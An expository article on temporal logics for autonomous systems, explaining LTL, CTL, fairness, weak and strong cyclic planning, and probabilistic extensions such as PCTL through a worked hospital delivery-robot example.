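# Temporal logics for uncertainty and plan quality in autonomous systems

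## Temporal logic as a language for plans

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Engineers use them to specify autonomous systems, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars, which choose their own actions in surroundings they only partly control. The two best-known are linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL). A formula of either logic is true or false. But autonomous systems act under uncertainty, and one plan can meet a requirement better than another, so researchers have extended both logics with probabilities, beliefs, costs, degrees of satisfaction and preferences.

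Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define a specification as a precise expression of what is required, preferred and prohibited. Engineers need one to check a design or to compute a plan that is correct from the start, and both tasks require wording with only one meaning. The instruction "Bring the medicine to the ward and don't fall down the stairs" does not specify whether a robot that waits at the depot forever has failed, or whether a fall after the delivery matters. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a work on translating natural language into temporal logic, argues for formal specifications on the grounds that natural language is inherently ambiguous, while a formal language has a fixed syntax and meaning.

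A specification also covers the system as a whole, where many faults arise from interactions between components. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with three simple components: a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits the steering rate at low speed. In a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow steering takes the car off its path, the safety system brakes, and the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, so the car can stutter in the middle of an intersection. A requirement on the car's behaviour over time, such as "whenever the car enters an intersection, it eventually leaves it", rules this out whichever component is at fault.

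### States and runs

A formula is true or false of a model, and the simplest model is a transition system. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition relation (which states can follow which, under which action), one or more initial states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling that assigns to each state the atomic propositions that are true there. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the ward", or *ward* for short. It can also describe the robot's surroundings, as in "there is a cup on the table", one of Tumova and colleagues' examples.

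A run is a sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … that starts in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. Much of the literature calls a run a path and the matching sequence of labels a trace or a word. If an action has several possible next states, the transition system lists them but not their probabilities. The standard definitions of LTL and CTL assume infinite runs, so a run that ends is usually extended by repeating its last state forever.

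Real robots move continuously, so a finite transition system is always an abstraction. One common way to build it is to divide the floor plan into cells so that the same propositions hold everywhere within a given cell.

### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. The grammar is short: every atomic proposition is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (φ and ψ), X φ (next φ) and φ U ψ (φ until ψ). The meaning follows the grammar. At position i of a run:

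- an atomic proposition holds if it is true in the state sᵢ;
- ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both φ and ψ do;
- X φ holds if φ holds at position i + 1;
- φ U ψ holds if there is a position j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

The run satisfies the formula if the formula holds at position 0. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails, now or later. The future includes the present, so F φ is true if φ holds now. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way.

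The until operator is stricter than the English word. "Wait here until I call" does not imply that a call will come, but φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. It is false on a run where ψ never happens, even if φ holds throughout. A weaker operator, φ W ψ, does not require ψ to happen if φ holds throughout.

A few combinations cover a large share of practical requirements.

| Formula | Meaning | Typical use |
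|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | p never happens | avoiding obstacles |
| F p | p happens at least once | reaching a goal |
| G F p | p happens again and again, without end | patrols, recharging |
| F G p | from some point on, p holds for good | settling into a stable condition |
| G (p → F q) | every p has a q at the same time or later | answering requests |

*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) describes a hospital robot whose whole task is a conjunction of G F formulas: G F (p ∧ f) ∧ G F (e ∧ f) ∧ G F (h ∧ m) ∧ G F n. The robot must keep returning forever to primary care and the emergency department with first-aid items, to the pharmacy with medicine, and to the maintenance department with or without a load.

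A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. A system can therefore fail both φ and ¬φ. For example, if a robot may either go to the ward or stay at the depot forever, the system fails F *ward* because the robot may stay at the depot, and it fails ¬F *ward* because the robot may go to the ward.

### Computation tree logic

A CTL formula specifies whether a property must hold on all runs or on some run. Formulas are true or false of a state, and every temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier: A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". This gives the pairs AX, EX, AF, EF, AG and EG, and the until forms A(φ U ψ) and E(φ U ψ). EF *ward* means that the robot can still reach the ward, and AF *ward* means that it will reach the ward whatever happens. A system satisfies a formula if all its initial states do. In *Computation tree logic*, Randour explains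 that LTL uses linear time, where each point of a trace has one possible future, while CTL uses branching time, where each point has several.

Many requirements can be expressed in either linear temporal logic (LTL) or computation tree logic (CTL). In *Model-Checking*, Kfoury (2018) treats the LTL formula G ¬p as equivalent to the CTL formula AG ¬p, and G (p → F q) as equivalent to AG (p → AF q). But each logic can also express some properties that the other cannot.

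The CTL formula AG EF *ward* means that the ward is reachable from every point of every run, whether or not the robot ever goes there. Katoen (2009), in *CTL, LTL and CTL\**, proves that it has no equivalent in LTL, using a system of two states. In a robot version of that system, the robot can stay at the depot or go to the ward, where the run ends. AG EF *ward* is true of this system, so an equivalent LTL formula φ would hold on every run, including the one that stays at the depot forever. Removing the transition to the ward leaves only that run, and φ is still true because removing runs never makes a true LTL formula false. AG EF *ward* is now false because the robot can no longer reach the ward, so φ cannot be equivalent to it.

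In the other direction, F G *wifi*, "from some point on the robot stays connected for good", has no equivalent in CTL. The obvious candidate, AF AG *wifi*, is not equivalent, as a three-state system shows. The robot may stay at the depot, which has reception, or leave through a dead spot and arrive at the ward, which has reception again and ends the run. Every run satisfies F G *wifi* because it either stays at the depot or crosses the dead spot once. AF AG *wifi* is false because a robot that stays at the depot could always still enter the dead spot, so its run never reaches a state from which *all* futures are connected. Katoen sketches a longer proof that rules out every other CTL formula. For each n, it uses two systems, one from each of two families, that differ on F G but satisfy the same CTL formulas of length n or less.

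A larger logic, CTL*, lifts the rule that quantifiers and temporal operators must alternate, and contains both LTL and CTL.

### Model checking and synthesis

Model checking computes whether, or how far, a model satisfies a formula. For LTL and CTL the answer is yes or no, and if a requirement on all runs fails, the checker can return a counterexample, which is a run that violates the requirement. Synthesis starts from the formula and computes a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far, so that the system satisfies the formula as well as possible. It can also establish that no policy satisfies the formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. For example, a proof about a robot whose brakes always work is no evidence about a robot with worn brakes.

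The field began with software. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that proof methods of the time dealt with programs that compute a result and halt, whereas an operating system should keep running and answer every request. He adopted the operators F and G from the logic of tenses to write this requirement as G (request → F grant). He also sketched a way to decide such formulas for finite-state systems, by deleting every state in which the grant holds and looking for an infinite, fairly scheduled run that starts from a request in the remaining states. The requirement holds exactly when no such run exists. Pnueli's definition of a system covered what he called "Robot driving programs", but he set aside quantitative questions, such as whether an answer comes within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

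CTL followed four years later. In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1981) synthesized from a temporal formula the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes. They also described a model-checking algorithm, which checks a finite-state program against a formula, and an experimental version was already running at Harvard. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla later gave a CTL procedure in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* whose running time grows linearly with the size of the formula and with the number of states and transitions.

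### Chance and choice

A transition system can show that the robot might fall on the stairs, but not how likely a fall is. Probabilistic models add this information. In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state, which sum to 1, and there are no actions to choose. The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence.

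*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a Markov chain extended with actions, where each action available in a state has its own probability distribution over next states. The controller selects an action, and the next state is drawn from that action's distribution. Once a policy σ fixes the action σ(s) taken in each state s, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The chain's probability of moving from s to s′ is the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′ under σ(s).

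Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from states to actions, so the action depends only on the current state. In general, a policy may also depend on the history, and then the states of the Markov chain must record the parts of the history that the policy uses. The simplest case is a fixed plan, which sets the actions in advance.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports that work with these models has shifted from verifying fixed systems towards synthesising policies. It says the shift is particularly visible in robotics, where people, unknown obstacles, and unreliable sensors and actuators make probabilities hard to avoid.

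### The delivery robot

The running example is a five-state MDP in which a robot has to carry medicine from a hospital depot to a ward. Real hospital delivery robots share corridors and elevators with people (*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, 2026), so a trip can easily go wrong. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

Each transition takes one minute. From the depot, the robot can take the corridor, which takes one minute, or the lift route, which takes three and so passes through two intermediate states.

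| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| depot | corridor | ward 0.9, depot 0.08, hazard 0.02 |
| depot | lift | lift 1, with probability 1 |
| lift 1 | continue | lift 2, with probability 1 |
| lift 2 | continue | ward 0.7, depot 0.3 |

The hazard is a fall on the stairs. The run ends when the robot reaches the ward or the hazard state. If the robot returns to the depot, it can choose either action again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The atomic propositions *depot*, *ward* and *hazard* are each true only in the state of the same name.

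"Always take the corridor" is a policy without memory. Under it, the run (depot, depot, ward) has probability 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 and takes two minutes. "Take the corridor first, and the lift after any return" needs one bit of memory, because the robot is at the depot both times and must record whether it has already tried the corridor. Under this policy, the run (depot, depot, lift 1, lift 2, ward) has probability 0.08 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.056 and takes four minutes.

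The requirement on the robot is

(¬*hazard*) U *ward*

or in words: the robot reaches the ward, and no hazard occurs before it does. The run depot, depot, ward satisfies it. The run depot, hazard violates it, and so does the run on which the robot returns to the depot forever, since until demands that the ward is actually reached. In CTL the same requirement needs a quantifier, either A((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) for all runs or E((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) for at least one, and the probabilities in the table have no influence on the truth of either formula.

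## What LTL and CTL cannot express

LTL and CTL cannot express how likely a run is or how well it meets the requirement. The delivery robot example shows both limitations, which researchers have tried to address within the two logics.

### Why probabilities change no verdict

If two models have the same states, labels and possible transitions but different transition probabilities, every LTL and CTL formula has the same truth value in both.

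A transition is possible if its probability is above 0, so the two models have the same runs. Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on the labels along it. So if every run of one model satisfies the formula, every run of the other does too.

For CTL, the proof is by induction on the length of the formula. An atomic proposition has the same value in both models because the labels are the same, and ¬ and ∧ preserve this. The value of A(φ U ψ) or E(φ U ψ) in a state depends only on which runs start there and where φ and ψ hold along them. Both models have the same runs, and by the induction hypothesis φ and ψ have the same values in every state, so A(φ U ψ) and E(φ U ψ) do too. The same argument works for AX and EX.

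Suppose a wet floor raises the risk of a fall in the corridor from 0.02 to 0.5 and lowers the chance of arrival from 0.9 to 0.42. Returns to the depot only delay the outcome. A robot that always takes the corridor therefore delivers the medicine with probability 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.98 on a dry floor and 0.42/0.92 ≈ 0.46 on a wet one. Every LTL and CTL formula has the same truth value in both cases. The truth values would also be the same if the risk were one in a billion, but a risk of exactly 0 removes the transition and can change them. The result can therefore depend on whether the modeller includes a rare accident, but not on how likely that accident is once included.

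The robot's requirement, (¬*hazard*) U *ward*, does not hold on all runs for either route. In the corridor, the robot may fall. The lift may be busy on every attempt, so that the robot returns to the depot forever. This endless run has probability 0, since the chance of n failed attempts in a row is 0.3ⁿ, or about 0.000006 for ten attempts. The requirement does hold on some run for both routes. Neither "on all runs" nor "on some run" therefore distinguishes the corridor policy, which fails in one delivery out of 46, from the lift policy, which succeeds almost surely (with probability 1).

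### Which statements about probability 1 fit into CTL

Some statements about probabilities 0 and 1 have an exact CTL equivalent. Katoen (2011) proves in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that EF a is true exactly when the probability of reaching a is above 0. This is because a run that reaches a does so after finitely many steps, and a product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive. It follows that AG a is true exactly when a holds forever with probability 1, so CTL can state that a fall has probability 0.

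Eventual arrival is harder to express. AF a implies that the system almost surely reaches a, but the lift policy shows that the converse fails. Katoen proves that no other CTL formula is equivalent to "F a almost surely" over all Markov chains. The proof uses an infinite row of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, whose indices can represent the number of deliveries waiting for a robot. At each step, a new order arrives with probability p, or the robot completes one with probability 1 − p. If p is 1/4, the robot almost surely clears its backlog and reaches s₀. If p is 3/4, a robot that starts with one waiting delivery reaches s₀ with probability only 1/3. The two chains have the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities, so every CTL formula has the same value in s₁ in both. No CTL formula can therefore be equivalent to "the robot almost surely reaches s₀", which is true in s₁ of the first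 chain and false in s₁ of the second. The same argument rules out LTL formulas.

On finite Markov chains, CTL does have an equivalent:

A((EF a) W a)

The formula requires a to stay reachable for as long as it has not happened. If the formula is false, the chain can enter a state from which a is impossible before a has happened. This occurs with positive probability, so the chain reaches a with probability less than 1. If the formula is true, the chain has a positive probability of reaching a within N steps from every state it can visit before a, where N is the number of states. Because there are finitely many states, these probabilities have a minimum ε > 0. The probability of missing a for kN steps is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. In the infinite backlog with p = 3/4, no such ε exists because the probability of ever clearing the backlog approaches 0 as the backlog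 grows.

LTL has no equivalent even on finite chains, for the same reason that it has none for AG EF *ward*. Any LTL formula that holds on all runs of the lift policy also holds when the lift is always busy and only the endless run remains, but in that case the robot never arrives.

### Fairness assumptions

Another way to handle endless bad luck is to assume it never happens. Katoen calls a run fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also visits each direct successor of that state infinitely often. The endless lift run is unfair because it keeps returning to *lift 2* without continuing to the ward. On a finite Markov chain, AF a is true over the fair runs exactly when the chain reaches a almost surely. The excluded runs have total probability zero, because a finite chain almost surely ends up in a set of states that it cannot leave and visits all of them infinitely often,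 as RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking* states.

If each state has its own atomic proposition, LTL can express the fairness assumption as a condition on the requirement: *fair* → ((¬*hazard*) U *ward*). The lift policy satisfies this formula on all runs. The corridor policy still fails because a run that ends in a fall is fair.

Fairness is an assumption about how the real lift behaves, and it may not hold. If the lift is out of service for the night, the robot's attempts all fail for the same reason, and trying again does not help. Fairness also sets no time limit, so a lift that is free once in a million attempts satisfies it, just as one that is free seven times in ten does.

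### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Planning researchers met the same problem in domains where an action has several possible outcomes with no assigned probabilities. They distinguish three kinds of plan. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) describes their implementation in a planner called MBP. For the delivery robot, the three kinds are as follows:

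| Kind of plan | Condition | CTL formula, checked under the plan | Corridor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | some run delivers safely | E((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) | yes | yes |
| Strong cyclic | safe delivery remains possible at every point | AG E((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) | no | yes |
| Strong | every run delivers safely | A((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) | no | no |

A strong cyclic plan captures trial and error, such as "try the lift until it works". *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) defines the notion in temporal logic and gives an algorithm that returns such a plan whenever one exists. According to D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), strong cyclic plans have arguably become the standard solution for planning with uncertain but observable outcomes. One reason is that some problems, such as the robot's, have no strong plan. Both of the robot's actions at the depot may lead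 back to the depot.

Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, ask how many grades of planning lie between weak and strong when the goal is an arbitrary LTL formula φ. They describe a game in which two players take turns choosing the outcomes of actions. Player A tries to make φ false, and player E tries to make it true. Each turn lasts for finitely many steps, except that the last player, if there is one, chooses all remaining outcomes. A sequence of letters in front of the formula gives the order of turns, and the plan meets the goal if player E can always win. A.φ is strong planning, and E.φ is weak planning. AE.φ requires that every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies φ. When the goal is to reach a state, this is strong cyclic planning.

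Pistore and Vardi prove that only eight sequences of A and E give different grades: A, E, AE, EA, AEA, EAE and the two infinite alternations, one starting with A and the other with E. Consecutive turns by the same player count as one, and AEAE is equivalent to AE. For goals of the form F q, the only distinct grades are weak, strong and strong cyclic planning.

A tower of blocks on a table that someone may bump at any time shows the effect of endless alternation between players A and E. If A moves first and E chooses everything afterwards, a plan can achieve both G F *tower* (the tower stands again and again) and F G *tower* (from some point on it stands for good). If the turns alternate forever, a plan can still achieve G F *tower* by rebuilding after every collapse, but not F G *tower*, because A can bump the table again on every turn. The planning algorithm takes time doubly exponential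 in the length of the formula, and strong planning for LTL goals is already that hard.

These grades improve on "all" or "some", but they depend only on which outcomes are possible. The lift remains the stronger plan even if it is free only once in a million attempts and the probability of a fall in the corridor is one in a billion. Bounds on probability, as in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), would reverse that judgement for a robot with limited time.

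### From checking a plan to finding one

The CTL formulas in the table are true or false of a plan already chosen. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Extended Reachability Goals*, Pereira and Barros argue that CTL is not enough to find one. They study goals with a condition to achieve and a condition to preserve on the way, such as reaching the ward while avoiding the hazard. CTL does not distinguish between transitions that belong to different actions. In the robot's full model, AG ¬*hazard* is false because the corridor may lead to a fall, yet the robot can make it true by always taking the lift. Checking the formula on the full model therefore does not show whether a suitable plan exists.

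CTL has more trouble if the condition to preserve concerns routes that the robot will not take. In one example of theirs, a robot must reach its goal and pass only through states from which it could get to a charging station within two steps. It need not go to the station. The natural CTL formula is

A((r ∨ AX r ∨ AX AX r) U g)

where r stands for a charging station and g for the goal. Pereira and Barros give a plan that meets the requirement, but the formula is false of that plan because the transitions under the plan do not include the unused routes to the stations. The formula is also false of the full model, where AX covers every action, including those that lead away from the stations.

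Pereira and Barros propose a logic called α-CTL, which changes the meaning of "next". Its counterpart of AX φ is true if some action's outcomes all satisfy φ. While the planner checks the formula, it collects the actions that make the formula true, and these form the plan. The goal formula also specifies whether the plan must be weak, strong cyclic or strong, which they call the quality of the solution. CTL can express this quality for a given plan, as the table shows, so they are objecting to the use of CTL for synthesis. Their notion of quality does not include cost or speed.

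A user may also want an agent to do its best. Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, points out that program specifications contain no goals of this kind. For the delivery robot, a strong cyclic plan is the best available because no strong plan exists. In a building with a reserved lift, the same plan might be a poor choice. The plan's runs are identical in both cases, so a CTL formula evaluated on those runs cannot distinguish the two cases. Zhao therefore proposes a language with quantifiers over policies.

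### Plans that meet a requirement equally

Even without uncertainty, a formula separates runs that satisfy it from runs that do not, but does not rank the runs within either group. The run (depot, ward) takes one minute and the run (depot, lift 1, lift 2, ward) takes three. Both satisfy (¬*hazard*) U *ward*, and so does a run on which the robot returns to the depot a thousand times before reaching the ward. Energy use makes no difference unless an atomic proposition refers to it. The safety margin makes no difference either. If *hazard* means coming within 50 centimetres of the stairs, a robot that passes at 51 centimetres does as well as one that stays three metres away.

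LTL and CTL also cannot distinguish degrees of failure. A robot that visits nine of ten wards and a robot that never leaves the depot both violate the requirement to visit all ten. Graded logics address this by replacing true and false with numbers.

*Strong Probabilistic Planning*, by Pereira, Barros and Cozman, shows that such ties affect planners. In its six-state example, a strong planning algorithm returns six plans and does not rank them, although one always takes four steps to reach the goal and another may reach it in two. A standard algorithm for MDPs instead returns a plan that reaches the goal in one step in 90% of runs but fails in the other 10%. The paper's method keeps only the strong plans with the shortest worst case, then uses the probabilities to choose the one with the best expected performance. The formula supplies the first criterion, but expected performance has to be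 specified outside it.

### Deadlines and counters

A defender of LTL can reply that delay and cost fit into the formula or into the states. For deadlines on the robot's runs, this is correct. Each transition takes one minute, so nested "next" operators can count the minutes:

- D₀ = *ward*
- Dₖ = *ward* ∨ (¬*hazard* ∧ X Dₖ₋₁)

The formula Dₖ is true if the robot delivers safely within k minutes, and each extra minute lengthens it by a fixed number of symbols. A run's delay is the smallest k for which it satisfies Dₖ, which is 1 for (depot, ward) and 3 for a first successful trip by lift. Checking Dₖ for increasing values of k therefore breaks the tie between individual runs.

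Deadline formulas work less well for policies. Under both the corridor and the lift policy, "all runs satisfy Dₖ" is false for every k, because of the possible fall and the possible endless return. "Some run satisfies Dₖ" is true from k = 1 for the corridor and from k = 3 for the lift. The formulas give the best and worst cases, and the worst case is the same for both policies.

The alternative is to add a counter to the state. For a ten-minute deadline, each state records the location and the elapsed time, either as a number from 0 to 10 or as "late". The robot's five states become at most 5 × 12 = 60, and the requirement becomes (¬*hazard* ∧ ¬*late*) U *ward*. A counter can also track failed attempts, packages on board or battery charge in whole percent. Checking different deadlines in this way can find the shortest one that a policy can guarantee. If some policy can guarantee delivery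 within 480 minutes, a binary search takes about nine checks.

So the reply works for whole numbers with a known bound, but it increases the number of states. An eight-hour clock in minutes and a battery gauge from 0 to 100 turn the five states into as many as 5 × 482 × 101 = 243,410. CTL model checking can handle that many, since its running time grows linearly with the size of the model, but each additional counter multiplies the number. If the eight-hour clock ran in milliseconds, it alone would have 28.8 million values.

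LTL cannot express the requirement that a robot never hands over more packages than it has picked up if there is no limit on its load. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton with finitely many states, whose current state is its only record of the past. Two different numbers of pick-ups, m < n, must therefore lead to the same state. From there, the automaton either accepts n deliveries in both cases or rejects them in both, although the requirement allows them only after n pick-ups. Adding a counter to the model does not solve the problem, because an unbounded counter needs infinitely many states. A counter that stops at some maximum keeps the model finite, but it records every larger number as that maximum.

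Continuous quantities, such as distance from the stairs or energy use, raise a similar problem. Rounding a bounded quantity leaves finitely many values, but two runs that differ by less than one rounding step can still tie. Smaller steps reduce the error but enlarge the model.

Even within a bounded range, counters do not record how likely a run is. With a three-minute deadline, a robot that always takes the corridor delivers on time with probability 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.08² × 0.9, or about 0.98. A robot that always takes the lift delivers on time with probability 0.7. The two policies still get the same verdicts in the model with the clock, because under each policy some runs deliver on time and others do not.

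## Requirements on the probability of success

A specification has to mention probabilities to rank the corridor above the lift under a three-minute deadline. Hansson and Jonsson added them to CTL in 1994. Their probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all runs" and "on some run" with a bound such as "with probability at least 0.95". Tumova and colleagues mention PCTL as a way to state requirements for robots with imprecise sensors or actuators.

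### Probabilistic computation tree logic

A PCTL formula is true or false at each state of a Markov chain. Atomic propositions, ¬ and ∧ work as in CTL. The new operator is P≥r [Φ], where r is a fixed number from 0 to 1 and Φ is X φ, φ U ψ or φ U≤k ψ. X and U have their usual meaning, and the step-bounded until U≤k also requires ψ to hold within k steps.

P≥r [Φ] is true in a state s if the runs that start in s and satisfy Φ have a total probability of at least r. The bound can also use >, ≤, < or =. F≤k φ stands for true U≤k φ, and P≥r [G φ] for P≤1−r [F ¬φ].

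With a bound of 0.99, the delivery robot's requirement becomes

P≥0.99 [(¬*hazard*) U *ward*]

The parts φ and ψ are themselves PCTL formulas, so they can contain further probability bounds. For example, P≥0.9 [(P≤0.01 [X *hazard*]) U *ward*] requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches the ward without taking any step that carries a risk above 1%. The inner bound limits the risk the robot takes, whether or not an accident follows. A robot that always takes the corridor therefore fails this requirement on every run, including the run (depot, ward), because its first step carries a 2% risk of a fall.

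### The robot's success probabilities

Let x be the probability that a robot which always takes the corridor delivers the medicine safely. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. With probability 0.08 the robot is back at the depot, where its chance of success is x again. A fall adds nothing. So

x = 0.9 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978.

For a robot that always takes the lift, the equation is y = 0.7 + 0.3y, which gives y = 1. Both policies meet a bound of 0.95, but only the lift policy meets a bound of 0.99.

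Adding a deadline changes the ranking. The requirement becomes P≥r [(¬*hazard*) U≤k *ward*], where k is the deadline in minutes. The table below gives the probabilities, with the highest that any policy can achieve in the last column.

| Deadline | Always corridor | Always lift | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.978 | 0.7 | 0.978 |
| 5 minutes | 0.978 | 0.7 | 0.992 |
| 6 minutes | 0.978 | 0.91 | 0.993 |
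| 9 minutes | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.998 |
| 12 minutes | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| none | 0.978 | 1 | 1 |

The lift's entries depend on how many trips fit into the deadline. One trip succeeds with probability 0.7, and time for a second raises the probability of success to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. The corridor's probability hardly changes after three minutes because by then almost every run has ended in a delivery or a fall. The lift's probability first exceeds the corridor's at twelve minutes.

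With five minutes, the best policy is to take the lift and, if that fails, to use the corridor for the remaining two minutes. Using the corridor for two minutes succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.972, so the whole policy succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.972 ≈ 0.992. This meets a bound of 0.99, which both simpler policies miss. To follow this policy, the robot has to track how much time is left.

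### LTL with a probability bound, and PCTL*

Another way to add probabilities is to put a single bound in front of an ordinary LTL formula. The formula P≥r [ψ] is true of a Markov chain if the runs that satisfy the LTL formula ψ have a total probability of at least r. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes a language of this kind for PRISM, a software tool that checks probabilistic models. The two approaches coincide for the robot's requirement, but in general each can express some requirements that the other cannot.

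Suppose a robot should visit both ward A and ward B, in either order, with probability at least 0.9. In LTL with a bound, this is P≥0.9 [F *A* ∧ F *B*]. PCTL excludes this formula because it allows only one temporal operator directly inside each bound. Bounding each visit separately, as in P≥0.9 [F *A*] ∧ P≥0.9 [F *B*], is valid PCTL but a weaker requirement. A robot that misses only ward A in 10% of runs and only ward B in another 10% satisfies it, but visits both wards in 80% of runs.

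No other PCTL formula works either. Suppose a robot goes first to ward A or ward B, with probability 1/2 each, and waits for a random time at each ward it visits. When it leaves A, it goes to B with probability q and otherwise goes home for good. When it leaves B, it goes to A with probability t and otherwise goes home for good. It visits both wards with probability (q + t)/2.

A PCTL formula compares finitely many probabilities with fixed bounds. In this model, the probability of an until formula without a deadline can depend on q or on t, but never on their average alone. If the probability of a step-bounded until or "next" formula depends on q or t, it also depends on the waiting time. We can therefore choose q, t and the waiting time so that (q + t)/2 is exactly 0.9 and none of the probabilities that vary with q equals a bound in the formula. A small enough decrease in q then doesn't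 change whether the formula is true, but the robot now visits both wards with probability below 0.9.

PCTL, in turn, can distinguish systems that every LTL formula treats alike. In the robot's table, chance decides at *lift 2* whether the trip succeeds. Imagine a second building where chance decides this as the robot leaves the depot. With probability 0.7 it enters a lift that will certainly take it to the ward, and with probability 0.3 one that will certainly bring it back. No atomic proposition distinguishes the two lifts. Both buildings produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities, so every LTL formula has the same probability in both. But the PCTL formula

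P≥1 [X P≥0.7 [F≤2 *ward*]]

is true only in the original building. It requires that after one minute the robot almost surely has a chance of at least 0.7 of reaching the ward within two more minutes. In the second building, a robot in the wrong lift has no such chance.

Nested probability bounds can rule out states from which the robot is too unlikely to succeed, even if their labels look normal. For example, a designer could require that, with probability 1, the robot never enters a state from which its probability of reaching a charger is below 0.95.

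PCTL* contains both PCTL and LTL with a probability bound. It allows any LTL formula inside a bound, and the parts of that formula can contain further bounds. For example,

P≥0.9 [F *A* ∧ F *B* ∧ G P≥0.95 [F *charger*]]

requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot visits both wards and always keeps a chance of at least 0.95 of reaching a charger.

### What a bound means when the robot has choices

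The robot's requirement has a single probability in a Markov chain, but in an MDP its probability depends on the policy, so a probability bound must specify which policies it applies to. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended PCTL and PCTL* to systems that combine random outcomes with nondeterministic choices. As Katoen explains, the operator P then covers every way of resolving these choices, so P≥r [Φ] is true only if Φ holds with probability at least r under every policy.

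A designer may instead want to know whether the best policy meets the bound, or whether one particular policy does. The answers differ for the delivery robot when the bound is 0.99 and there is no deadline.

| Question | Probability to compare with 0.99 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does every policy meet the bound? | the lowest over all policies, 0.978 | no |
| Does the best policy meet it? | the highest over all policies, 1 | yes |
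| Does "always take the corridor" meet it? | the policy's own, 0.978 | no |

Every policy meets an upper bound such as P≤0.01 [F *hazard*] if the highest probability of reaching the hazard under any policy is at most 0.01, and at least one policy meets it if the lowest probability is at most 0.01.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether every policy meets the bound, from strategy synthesis, which searches for a policy that does. PRISM can also compute the lowest or highest probability across all policies. In one example, they ask for the highest probability that a robot on a six-cell grid can reach its goal while avoiding a hazard. They report that a policy without memory is enough to maximize the probability of reaching a target. For LTL formulas in general, the best policy may need finite memory, but it never needs to choose at random.

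Whether a requirement should hold for every policy or for at least one depends on who makes the choices in the model. Kwiatkowska and Parker mention two kinds of choice, the scheduling of parallel components and the instructions issued by a controller. If the designer does not control the scheduling, the requirement should hold for every schedule. The designer does choose the controller's instructions, so one good policy is enough. If a model contains both kinds of choice, neither requirement fits, and it is better to treat the model as a game between the robot and its surroundings.

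Using the wrong reading can lead a designer to reject a good design. Suppose the designer adds an action that lets the robot wait at the depot for a minute. One policy now waits forever, so the lowest probability of delivery is 0. Every lower bound above 0 therefore fails when checked over all policies, although taking the lift still delivers almost surely.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A designer calculates that the highest probability of success is 1 and approves the robot, but its planner always takes the corridor to save time, and one delivery in 46 ends in a fall. The result of 1 applies only to a robot that follows a policy that maximizes the probability of success.

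Checking requirements one at a time causes a related problem. Suppose the robot must deliver safely with probability at least 0.99, and within three minutes with probability at least 0.95. The lift meets the first bound and the corridor meets the second, so a separate search for the best policy succeeds each time. No policy meets both:

- If the robot starts with the lift, it arrives within three minutes with probability at most 0.7.
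- If it starts with the corridor, it falls on the first attempt with probability 0.02, so it delivers safely with probability at most 0.98.
- If it chooses between them at random, it must start with the corridor at least 90% of the time to be punctual enough. The risk of a fall is then at least 0.018, which is still too high.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe multi-objective model checking, which searches for a single policy that meets several bounds.

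If P ranges over every policy, a requirement and its apparent negation can both be false. At the depot, P≥0.99 [(¬*hazard*) U *ward*] is false because taking the corridor gives a probability below 0.99, and P<0.99 [(¬*hazard*) U *ward*] is false because taking the lift gives at least 0.99. The first result therefore doesn't mean that the robot is bound to miss 0.99.

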